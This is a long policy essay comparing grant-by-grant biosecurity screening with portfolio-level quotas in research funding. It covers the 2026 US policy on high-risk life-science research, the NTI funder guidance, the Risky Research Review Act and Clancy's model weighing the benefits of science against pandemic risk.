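# Portfolio quotas versus grant-by-grant screening for dual-use risk in research funding

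## How funding science can add to catastrophic risk

Governments, charities and companies pay for scientific research because they expect it to make people healthier, richer or safer. Some of this research is dual-use, meaning it has a good purpose but its results or materials could also cause serious harm. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, may help both vaccine makers and someone who wants to start an epidemic. The possible harm from most grants is small and stays close to the laboratory, but a few projects could hurt people on the scale of a pandemic. Faster scientific progress as a whole could also cause harm on that scale, though less directly.

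Funders have four broad ways to respond. They can review each proposal for danger, set a target for their grants as a whole, pay for protective work, or charge projects for the risk they create. Which of these can work depends a good deal on the sort of risk a funder faces and how it picks projects.

### What the ordinary test leaves out

A funder normally weighs a proposal's scientific merit against its cost. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of research, uses its *Simplified Peer Review Framework* for most research grant applications due since January 2025. Outside scientists give one score for the importance of the work and another for its rigour and feasibility. They also judge whether the team has the skills and resources it needs. Then they give an overall score for the likelihood that the project will have a strong and lasting influence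 on its field.

NIH reviewers consider danger mainly as a question of biohazards, which may lower a proposal's overall score. NIH's instruction covers hazards to laboratory staff and the environment. This arguably includes an accidental release, but it does not include misuse of the published results by someone else. Reviewers also used to comment on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law specially controls, but their comments could not change the score. NIH staff now do that check before the agency awards the money.

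The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, tests each proposed programme with eight questions that its director George Heilmeier drew up in the 1970s. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* includes "What are the risks?" ARPA-H, a US health agency, uses the same questions. Its guide, *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026), defines the risks as reasons the programme might fail, rather than risks to the public. The earlier version, *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), had ten questions, the last of them about how a programme might be misperceived or misused, with a prompt about whether "bad actors" could exploit the results. It also had a line about dual use under the heading of risks. ARPA-H has since removed both the question and the line. A candidate can now answer all eight questions without considering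 misuse, though ARPA-H describes the guide as not exhaustive, so its staff may still raise misuse in conversation.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a decision. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out that reviewers already count some benefits to society as part of scientific merit. The costs they count are mostly direct financial ones, so the dangers a project creates for other people rarely count against it.

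Farquhar and colleagues illustrate who pays for an accident with the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, in England, which began with badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Economic theory predicts that people who do not bear a risk will take more of it than is good for society. Farquhar and colleagues accept the usual arrangement for most biology, where the danger has historically been local and ordinary safety rules cope with it, but they think it fails when a project carries a small chance of a very large catastrophe.

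### One dangerous project, or faster progress everywhere

Project-specific risk is danger that comes from one identifiable project. The standard example is from 2012, when research groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Critics who feared an accident or deliberate misuse could identify the experiment, the laboratory and the grant. A funder that refused such a grant would remove the danger, or at least its own contribution to it if someone else paid for the work.

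Diffuse risk comes from the faster progress of a whole field, and nobody can trace it to one project. Matt Clancy, an economist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Suppose a philanthropist funds experiments on peer review, and the experimenters find a way to identify people who are unusually good at picking promising science. Research then moves 10% faster, and after ten years it is about a year ahead of where it would have been. If a cheap genetic engineering technology that almost anyone could use to cause a pandemic would otherwise have arrived in year ten, it now arrives in year nine.

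The world is exposed to the dangerous technology for an extra year, and the loss could be larger than that. If a strong defence was also due in year ten, it would have been in place when the technology arrived, but now the technology comes first. The philanthropist never funded a dangerous experiment, and the original proposal described only a study of reviewers.

Clancy thinks funders can, to some extent, speed up the good science and leave the rest alone, and his employer tries to do this in biology and AI. But improvements such as better peer review or easier visas for skilled immigrants can't be targeted this way, because they raise the output of every field at once. Distant consequences are also harder to predict. Clancy mentions video games, which created the demand for chips that do many calculations in parallel, and the web, which accumulated a vast amount of text. Both looked harmless,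 and together they supplied the ingredients of large language models.

In a 1955 essay, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs" and that attempts to wall off military science hold for perhaps five years. The economist Clancy (2023) quotes the essay at length in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, but he is less gloomy. He argues that if AI is about to transform society, a lead of several years for protective technology could be quite valuable.

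Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. To estimate the diffuse risk, he relies on a 2022 tournament in which about 170 people forecast threats to humanity. The superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave a 1.5% chance that by 2050 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The subject experts gave 8%. In Clancy's model, deaths on the scale that either group expected do not outweigh the benefits of science, but a catastrophe that ended civilisation could. He puts the experts' forecasts of the annual risk of extinction at 140 times the superforecasters'. Berger and Oehlsen's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* reports that his colleagues on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team think the forecasts he used badly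 underestimate the danger.

Faster science may also reduce risk. Clancy describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. In the model, growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but it can shorten the dangerous period enough to lower total risk. It is therefore arguable whether the diffuse effect of faster science raises or lowers risk, while there is little doubt that a laboratory leak raises it. Many grants fall between these two cases. A project to make a common laboratory technique cheaper is easy to identify, but its danger depends on what hundreds of later users do.

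### Four responses

Grant-by-grant screening means reviewing each proposal for risk, then approving, changing or refusing it. It suits project-specific risk because each project has a definite plan to review and people who can change it. One example is the US government's 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, the government's term for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. Screening does little to reduce diffuse risk. The study of peer reviewers in Clancy's example would pass, and approving it would be the right decision when considering that study alone.

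A portfolio quota is a target for a funder's grants as a whole, usually a minimum share for work that lowers risk. The funder accepts that it cannot tell which grant will make a danger arrive sooner, so it tries to offset the total risk. Coefficient Giving, for instance, makes grants to improve how science works and reserves about 20% of them for projects that should help biosecurity. Quotas address risk spread across many grants but do not protect against a single catastrophic project, because a funder could meet its target and still pay for the experiment that starts a pandemic.

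Defensive work is research meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as vaccines, pathogen detection or software repair. A funder that believes others spend too little on this work has reason to pay for it, even without a quota. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is true of AI, because the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe spread so widely that companies lack a strong commercial reason to pay for enough prevention. Funding defensive work is part of a wider strategy called differential technology development, which aims to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The strategy can help against both kinds of risk, since a system that finds new pathogens in wastewater is useful whether the pathogen escaped from a known laboratory or came from a stranger using a cheap tool. But defensive work sometimes depends on progress in the rest of science. Berger and Oehlsen note that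 wastewater detection of this sort became feasible only after engineers developed machines that read genetic material in bulk at low cost.

Farquhar and colleagues propose pricing the externality by having risk experts estimate a project's expected harm in money and add it to the cost of the grant. If a project costs *C* and has a probability *p* of causing damage *D*, its full cost is *C* + *pD*. A hypothetical $1 million project with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected harm of $1 million, so reviewers would ask whether it is worth $2 million.

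The estimate could come from an insurer, if the law made laboratories liable for accidents and required them to buy cover, or from a public body that assessed the danger and collected a charge. Either way, reviewers would still judge scientific promise, and nobody would have to estimate the benefits of research, which Farquhar and colleagues consider far harder to quantify than the chance of an accident. Pricing suits project-specific risk because there has to be someone to charge. They also suggest a single charge for a whole category of similar work to reduce paperwork, which would extend pricing slightly beyond individual projects.

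A funder can combine all of these. It might screen the few proposals that involve dangerous pathogens, reserve a share of its remaining money for lowering risk, and spend that share on defensive work. Under the public version of pricing, the charge on risky projects could pay for part of society's preparation against accidents and attacks.

### How funders choose projects

At NIH, applications go through two levels of peer review, then staff draw up funding plans and the director of the relevant institute or centre makes the final decision. Some institutes used to publish cut-off scores, called paylines, so applicants knew roughly where they stood. Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding Strategy* that NIH no longer allows paylines and that directors weigh merit together with the agency's mission,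 "program balance", career stage, geography and the money available. NIH can therefore screen for dual-use risk grant by grant, because it has experts and staff who handle individual applications. Its directors also have some of the freedom that a quota would require, since they may pass over an application with a better score for the sake of balance. However, the balance they describe is among kinds of science rather than levels of danger.

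However, the panels have limited capacity. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, most meetings up to the October 2026 funding round were to discuss only 30–35% of applications, instead of the usual half or so. Applications in the middle third could still be funded without discussion, so the rest of the panel might never hear one reviewer's concern about such a proposal.

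DARPA lets individual programme managers define the programmes on which it spends its budget, which was $4.3 billion for the 2026 financial year. These managers typically stay for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) notes that they may ask outsiders for opinions but need not follow them.

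Goldstein and Kearney studied the effects of such freedom at ARPA-E, a similar agency for energy research, where outside experts score every full proposal and a programme director then recommends which to fund. In data from 2009 to 2015, about half of the funded projects were selected despite low scores, and directors tended to favour proposals on which the experts disagreed. These projects did as well as the others on short-term measures. The figures show that directors readily overrule reviewers, but not how they treat a warning about public harm, because the experts were scoring impact on the agency's mission, technical merit, qualifications and management. A manager with this much discretion can build protection into a programme from the start or drop a worrying line of work without convening a committee, but doesn't have to act on an outside expert's warning. According to DARPA's *Structured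 for innovation*, the agency does give its managers a visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications.

Large philanthropies often work with small staffs. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical case in which one investigator finds a possible grantee, spends one to three months investigating, and writes up the case for a manager and senior leadership. The usual process does not include an outside review panel, and certain senior staff can spend small pools of money without the standard approval. The staff is small for the sums involved. In a 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of the AI team expected about $1 billion in AI grants that year from the main donor and thought a new recruit would likely move more than $30 million in the first twelve months. A funder like this can adopt a quota quickly, because a few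 people can see the whole portfolio and have the authority to shift it. Specialist screening of every grant would be harder, because it would take time from investigators who are already in short supply.

AI companies support outside researchers with money or with access to their models, such as free usage. Company staff choose the recipients under company rules. Providing access gives a company control that a cash grant doesn't, because the company can limit what a researcher does with a model and can end the access midway through a project. But the companies' own research programmes are much larger than this outside support. Clancy left AI out of his model partly because the major laboratories driving its progress operate outside academic science. Managers in these companies allocate computing power and staff time to internal projects, so there may be no grant proposal to screen and no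 grant to count towards a quota.

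## The case for reviewing each grant

When there is a written proposal, a funder can ask what would happen if the work succeeded and decline to pay for it if the answer is alarming. Supporters of grant-by-grant screening consider this the most direct protection a funder has. They argue that a few projects carry most of the danger and are easiest for a funder to stop before they start. They also want someone to be accountable for each approval.

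### A few projects may carry most of the danger

Suppose a funder supports 10,000 projects. Ten each have a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, and each of the others has a one-in-a-billion chance. The ten then account for about 99% of the total risk. A funder that found and refused all ten would remove nearly all of the risk by giving up a thousandth of its portfolio. Refusing only five would remove about half. If the funder instead moved a fifth of its money to harmless work, without checking which projects were dangerous, it would expect to remove about a fifth of the risk.

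These figures are invented, and nobody has measured a real portfolio so precisely. But funders that screen grants act as if risk were spread this unevenly across them. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that in some clear cases the possible benefits of biological research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere.

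The government first tried to pick out these cases in 2025 and suspended 40 projects, according to a Chinese-language news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). NIH alone supports tens of thousands of grants, so this was a short list, as supporters of screening would expect. However, about half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so officials may have found a small group of projects without finding the most dangerous ones. The argument for screening depends on reviewers being able to recognise danger in a written proposal, and critics doubt that they reliably can.

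### Acting before the work exists

A dangerous result is hard to take back. By the time the H5N1 bird flu studies caused public alarm, the new strains already existed, and much of the argument was about how much detail the journals should print. A funder that refuses such a project at the start can prevent both the strain and the publication. It can also ask for a safer design before the team has hired staff or collected data, when changes are easier to make.

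The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US charity, launched the *International Bio Funders Compact*, a public pledge, with CEPI, which funds vaccine development. NTI's argument for it is that funders have a great deal of leverage at the start of a project, but most do not rigorously review proposals for biosecurity. Private funders often have few safeguards or none. A charity cannot inspect a laboratory by force or prosecute anyone, so the conditions on its money may be the only control it has.

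Funders that sign the compact promise to review proposals before funding them and to check on grantees afterwards. They also agree to write a plan for this, put a person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders. The three signatories NTI lists (CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio) already work on epidemics or biosecurity. The pledge would probably change more at a general science funder, where staff have less reason to think about misuse.

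Refusing a grant does less good if the researchers can find the money elsewhere. The US policy only partly addresses this. Universities and companies that receive federal money for the life sciences must report any dangerous gain-of-function research they carry out with other money. Institutions that take no federal money don't have to, but officials encourage them to follow equivalent procedures and warn that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

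### Somebody has to sign

Screening also leaves a record of who judged a project safe. At Pirbright, such a record would have given prosecutors looking for a negligent party a statement to check and a person to question, though it would not have repaired the drains. A funder that manages only its overall balance of risk has no such record when a single grant goes wrong.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the NIH director also appeals to personal responsibility, asking all scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, including those outside the official definition of high risk. On this view, the researcher who knows the work best should review it first, and later committees serve partly to check that the researcher did so seriously.

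### From the 2012 rules to the 2026 ban

The US government began a formal review of dual-use biology in 2012, when it told agencies to check the research they funded on 15 especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it made universities responsible for identifying and managing such projects too. That October, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017. By then officials had written a framework under which a health department panel would review proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens before an agency funded them.

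*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules into one system with two categories. Category 1 covered research on certain biological agents and toxins that could produce specified dangerous results. Category 2 covered work that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and called for further review at the federal department level. The government allowed a year for preparation. NIH published its own instructions in January 2025, and West and Bohn (2025) explained them to university administrators in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. One rule barred federal funding for either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

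The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a stop to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and for a replacement policy. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy on 7 May, so the unified system that universities had spent a year preparing for governed NIH grants for about a day, if at all. According to NIH's *Implementation Update*, the agency also stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research.

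In June 2025 NIH went further and ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended the rest until the new policy was in place and refused to consider exceptions.

The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply, but it misses newly discovered or made microbes. A test based on consequences can cover any pathogen, though somebody has to predict what the experiment will do.

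### One proposal under the 2026 policy

Imagine a virologist at an American university who wants to know why a virus infects some animals and not others. One of her planned experiments might leave the virus able to infect a new species. She has to compare her plan with the seven outcomes in the U.S. Government policy:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life);
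2. disrupting a helpful immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist drugs or other protective measures, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

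Her experiment matches the fifth outcome, but it counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include an outbreak that sends so many people to hospital that the health system cannot function properly, and trade losses in an important farm product. If the virus could not do serious damage even in its new host, she could treat the project as ordinary research.

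She also has to judge how likely the outcome is. No federal agency may fund an experiment that is meant to produce the outcome or has "a substantial risk" of doing so. If the outcome is only a realistic possibility, the work counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after an outside review. She can disregard an outcome that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Officials gave no number for either boundary, so two virologists could disagree in good faith about whether a 5% chance is substantial or only a realistic possibility.

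The ban is also not absolute. According to a footnote to the definition, assessors should weigh possible harm against the work's contribution to medical countermeasures such as vaccines and treatments. This seems to let a project's benefits affect whether it counts as dangerous.

Before she applies, the virologist must sign an attestation stating whether her proposal falls in a restricted category. She has to consider biological and physical risks as well as "informational" and "epistemic" ones, and the drafters did not define epistemic risk. The rules mostly exempt purely computational work, but hers involves a real virus.

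Since her experiment might qualify, she also needs the help of her university's institutional review entity. This committee must have at least five members with enough expertise to review the work and no conflict of interest. She and the committee write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

The heavier paperwork begins only if the agency is considering funding the project. The virologist and the committee then write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment so that it does not fall under the ban, and safeguards such as better cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory and early notice to journals.

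By definition, this plan is not a way to allow potential dangerous gain-of-function research, yet agencies may fund such research after review. Perhaps the drafters expect the team to change the experiment until the dangerous outcome is no longer a realistic possibility. Agencies will have to clarify the plan's purpose in their guidance, because a university cannot write a good plan without knowing it.

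The agency sends the assessment and plan to a single independent review panel that serves the whole federal government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, laboratory safety, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies can contribute information. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. For a declared emergency or research critical to national security, agency heads may request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days.

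The panel only makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The panel is also not fully independent, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it, though members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. A panel like this may still be more detached than the staff who wanted to fund the virologist, especially because it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

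If she gets the grant, her university committee must check the project at least once a year. If the virus unexpectedly gains an ability that may bring the work under the ban, she must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. The drafters were right to include this rule, since a proposal can describe only what a researcher expects. But the rule also shows a weakness in the argument for acting before the work exists, because by the time she reports a surprise, the altered virus is already in her laboratory.

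Her proposal went to the panel because she declared the risk. Most researchers will sign a negative attestation, meaning that they see no such risk. The panel may audit up to 25% of these each year, but it doesn't have to audit any. Agencies must separately review the attestation on every proposal they consider funding, so a false statement has to get past them as well.

Someone who files a negative attestation they know is false may lose current federal grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. A researcher who fails to recognise and report a danger that nobody had anticipated may face the same penalty. The university can also be liable. Each funding agreement must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government seek three times its losses from anyone who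 knowingly makes a false claim for money.

These rules give a careful researcher good reason to report too much. Declaring a harmless project may mean extra paperwork and a delay of three months or more, but if she fails to declare a dangerous one, she could lose her laboratory's main source of income for five years. She might also study something else instead, and the public would lose the benefits of a project that no panel had judged too dangerous.

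Scientists interviewed for the 虎嗅网 report had related worries. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, thought the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall accused its drafters of wanting to discourage all research on infectious disease. Her claim is hard to test, and the policy's purpose section explicitly protects the development of medical countermeasures. Lipsitch's complaint has firmer support in the text, because the policy's two most important boundaries depend on the words "substantial" and "non-trivial".

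A foreign partner could cause the virologist a different problem. Federal agencies cannot fund any life-science research in a country of concern, however harmless the project. This ban isn't really screening, since no reviewer has to consider what the experiment might do. For work in other countries, agencies must check whether the institution meets US safety standards.

### What was in place by December 2026

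In early December 2026, much of this system seems not to have been in place. The policy gives agencies 90 days to create the review panel. One passage gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives 180; NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120. The list of foreign entities of concern was also due within 120 days. The 90-day and 120-day deadlines had passed by the end of November, whether counted from the date on the document or from its release. There was no clear public sign of the guidance, the list or a working panel.

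In August, NIH published a draft biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), that proposes replacing the agency's nearly 50-year-old guidelines on genetic engineering with rules for research on all biohazards. The policy would strengthen the role of the committees that oversee laboratory safety and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It does not include guidance on how a university should decide whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes.

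The delay matters most to the researchers whose projects NIH paused in 2025. Their work stays on hold until the agency has set its own requirements, and the wider federal suspension continues until the review panel also exists. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees and appoint an official contact. The United States has so far stopped these projects as a group while it prepares to review them individually, much as it did between 2014 and 2017. A general stop keeps dangerous work from continuing with federal money, but it applies equally to a harmless tuberculosis study and an experiment that could start a pandemic.

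### Checking for danger after merit

Charities and other funders outside the US government can use *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, which the charity NTI published in 2025 to help funders carry out the compact. Lipsitch contributed to it. NTI advises funders to judge scientific merit first and review only the shortlisted proposals for danger, so a funder that shortlists 50 of 500 proposals needs its safety experts to look at only those 50.

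The review starts with a quick screen. For laboratory work, the funder asks whether the proposal involves a pathogen with known epidemic potential, a change that could make a biological agent capable of large-scale harm, or an agent whose potential for such harm is unknown. If none of these applies, the project goes through the usual safety and ethics checks. NTI expects its screen to spare low-risk research from delay. The third criterion is useful because a newly discovered virus might not be on any list of dangerous pathogens.

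When a proposal raises concern, the funder assesses in detail how much harm an accident or misuse could cause and how likely that is, given the procedures, the laboratory, its safety staff and the institution's record. The funder then compares the project with safer ways of reaching the same goal. For instance, a researcher might learn enough by comparing existing strains, or the funder might do as much for public health by spending the money on a vaccine instead. Considering other uses of the money goes beyond the usual question of whether an experiment is safe enough.

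NTI sets four conditions for research that could cause widespread harm. The team must show that it can work safely, securely and responsibly, and that it has reduced the remaining risk as far as it can. It must also give good reason to expect substantial public health benefits soon, with a plausible plan for sharing them fairly around the world, and show that no safer research could achieve the same ends. These conditions put the burden of proof on the applicant. They would be hard to meet for a project that seeks basic knowledge about a pathogen, because any practical benefits may be decades away or never come.

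The funder's last task is to agree on precautions. It checks the laboratory's safety arrangements, the plan for handling sensitive results, and what the team will do if it finds something unexpectedly dangerous. A funder may also pay to improve a laboratory's safety instead of rejecting its proposal. This could help good teams in poorer countries, whom a pass-or-fail test might exclude.

Reviewing merit first saves effort, but a dangerous proposal that fails on merit then gets no safety review, and its author can take it to another funder, which receives no warning. Staff may also have become attached to a shortlisted project by the time they consider its dangers. The US policy avoids part of this problem by asking every applicant for an attestation before submission, while reserving the full assessment for proposals that an agency is seriously considering. That seems sensible for a large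 government funder, but a charity with a few staff might reasonably prefer NTI's order.

### Giving the decision to an independent board

Under both of these systems, the organisation that wants to fund the research decides whether it is too dangerous. A funding agency has an interest in its own programmes going ahead, so there is a good case for letting someone else judge the risk. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters, would give that job to a nine-member Life Sciences Research Security Board, whose decisions would bind federal agencies.

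The board would have an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None could have worked for the federal government in the three years before appointment. Members who had taken part in high-risk research would have to disclose it, and the board could remove them from a decision. This would reduce conflicts of interest, though it might exclude some of the people who best understand the experiments.

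Applicants would declare under penalty of perjury whether their work was high-risk, a category that covers gain-of-function research and dual-use research on the most dangerous pathogens. The agency would check the declaration and notify the board at least 30 days before making any life-science award. The board could review a proposal even if the applicant and the agency had both considered it safe, and it would make the final decision in any dispute over whether a project was high-risk. Over time, its decisions might show researchers what counts as high-risk, which the 2026 policy leaves unclear.

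The board would have 120 days to vote on whether the agency could fund a high-risk project and on the minimum safety precautions. Members would have to consider the threat to health and national security, the expected benefits, and whether safer research could produce the same benefits. Because no single factor would decide the matter, the bill would let a majority approve an experiment that the 2026 policy bans outright, if members thought its benefits justified the risk.

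The bill is also more lenient towards honest mistakes than the 2026 policy. It directs agencies to start proceedings against applicants who knowingly make a false declaration or knowingly fail to report a change, whereas a researcher under the 2026 policy may face penalties for not recognising a danger. In an emergency, agencies could ask the board for a quick decision and fund the work temporarily if they heard nothing for 15 days. This avoids a deadly delay during an outbreak, but a risky project could start because an overworked board failed to answer.

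The board could be overworked. It would receive notice of every federal life-science award, but the bill would allow it $30 million a year and up to 25 staff besides the executive director. It could not examine each award closely, so it would still depend on applicants' declarations and agencies' checks to find most of the dangerous proposals.

The sponsors have already narrowed the bill's scope. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), the first version, included collecting or monitoring potential pandemic pathogens in its definition of high-risk research. Disease surveillance, a form of defensive work, could therefore have needed the board's approval. The 2025 version removed those activities from the definition and added the seat for a biosafety expert.

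The bill has had support from both parties. According to Herrin, in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*, the Senate's homeland security committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025, and a Republican member had introduced a companion bill in the House. The committee formally reported the Senate bill without amendment that September. Modern Action, an advocacy site that tracks legislation, lists it as still awaiting a vote by the full Senate. If it has not become law when a new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

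## The case for setting targets across the portfolio

Screening has little effect on the danger that ordinary research adds by speeding up whole fields. Supporters of portfolio targets think funders should keep funding this research because science does so much good. They want funders to offset the added risk, either by spending a set share of their budgets on work that lowers risk or by limiting the total danger of everything they fund.

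How much a funder should do depends on the size of the added risk. If the risk is trivial, a target takes money away from better projects. If the risk is greater than the benefits of science, the funder shouldn't be speeding science up at all. Clancy built an economic model to compare the risk with the benefits.

### A year without science

Clancy imagines that the world stops doing science for one year and then carries on as before. People lose some income and health but gain an extra year before what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups or even individuals could engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. In the model, this period begins in about 2038 and lasts until some great change, such as transformative AI, makes the past a poor guide to the future.

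He estimates that new technology adds about 1% a year to income per person in the United States. He assumes that a year's pause in science would eventually cut this to 0.75% for one year. Growth would then recover, but incomes would stay a quarter of a percent lower than without the pause. The pause would also set progress in health back by about seven months.

People would not feel these losses for a long time. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks or months. New science may therefore endanger people decades before most of them benefit from it.

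He explains the comparison with a parent who cares about a child, born just as the dangerous period begins, and about a future grandchild. Each life has the same value, *U*, and *d* is the extra chance of dying in each dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so one more year of danger costs the parent 2*dU*. A year of science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The parent should want science to continue as long as

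2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%,

which means that *d* must be below about 0.2% a year.

The full model, which counts everyone alive now and in the future, gives a similar result. Science stops being worthwhile if the dangerous period adds about 0.13 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death, or 0.15 in a version with a simpler treatment of health. Clancy had put the break-even figure at 0.2–0.5% before he revised the report in May 2024, so the revision made the model less favourable to science. Even the lowest of these figures would mean more than 10 million extra deaths a year with today's population, roughly the number that *The Economist* attributed to covid-19 in 2021.

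### What forecasters expected

Clancy estimated the size of the danger using the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts made their own predictions, then argued online and revised them. Many spent dozens of hours on the task. He converted their answers about engineered pandemics into yearly risks, which required many assumptions, for example that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average.

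| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which faster science is a bad bet, in years of present world welfare | 19,000–91,000 | 95–472 |

At today's population, the superforecasters expected roughly 170,000 extra deaths in an average year and the experts about 3 million. Both figures are well below the break-even point. If deaths were the only concern, the value of science would fall by less than a third under the experts' forecast and would hardly change under the superforecasters'.

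There were up to 89 superforecasters, but only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so a few people could have moved the experts' median a long way.

### When the worst case is extinction

So far the model covers only disasters from which society recovers. Clancy then adds the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone or ends advanced civilisation. The two groups' estimates of this chance differ by a factor of about 140. The expected loss from an extra year of danger is now that year's chance of extinction multiplied by the value of everything that would have come afterwards.

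He measures this value in years of present world welfare, each equal to the total wellbeing of everyone now alive over one year. On the superforecasters' forecasts, his figures imply that a year of science has a net benefit of about 0.03 years of present welfare, or 11 days. The superforecasters put the yearly risk of extinction at one in 625,000. Multiplying 0.03 by 625,000 gives about 19,000, so the risk outweighs the benefit of faster science only if the future is worth more than 19,000 years of present welfare. The experts put the risk at one in 4,375, and on their forecasts the threshold falls to 95 years. The higher figures in the table come from the simpler version of the model.

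The same view of the future can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about science, depending on whose forecast one trusts. Clancy gives the example of the economist Tyler Cowen, who once said he expected around 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecast is a strong reason to worry about faster science, but the superforecasters' forecast probably isn't.

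Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right, for three reasons. First, the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to expect less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Second, people who were worried about AI also gave much higher odds of a catastrophe from asteroids or volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. Third, experts in a 2014 study estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups over the following years. Their estimates implied between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, and apparently there was one.

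These are fairly weak reasons to suspect that the experts are too pessimistic. Someone can be good at guessing other people's opinions without knowing much about viruses, and a single count of small attacks is little evidence of how likely an enormous one is.

Clancy's colleagues on the biosecurity team think these forecasts are far too low. Berger and Oehlsen, who are among their leaders, call the team's view "unusually plausible" because of its expertise and because of evidence that has come out since the tournament. They don't say which evidence, but later forecasts give some idea of how opinion has changed.

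The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already reached it by April 2025.

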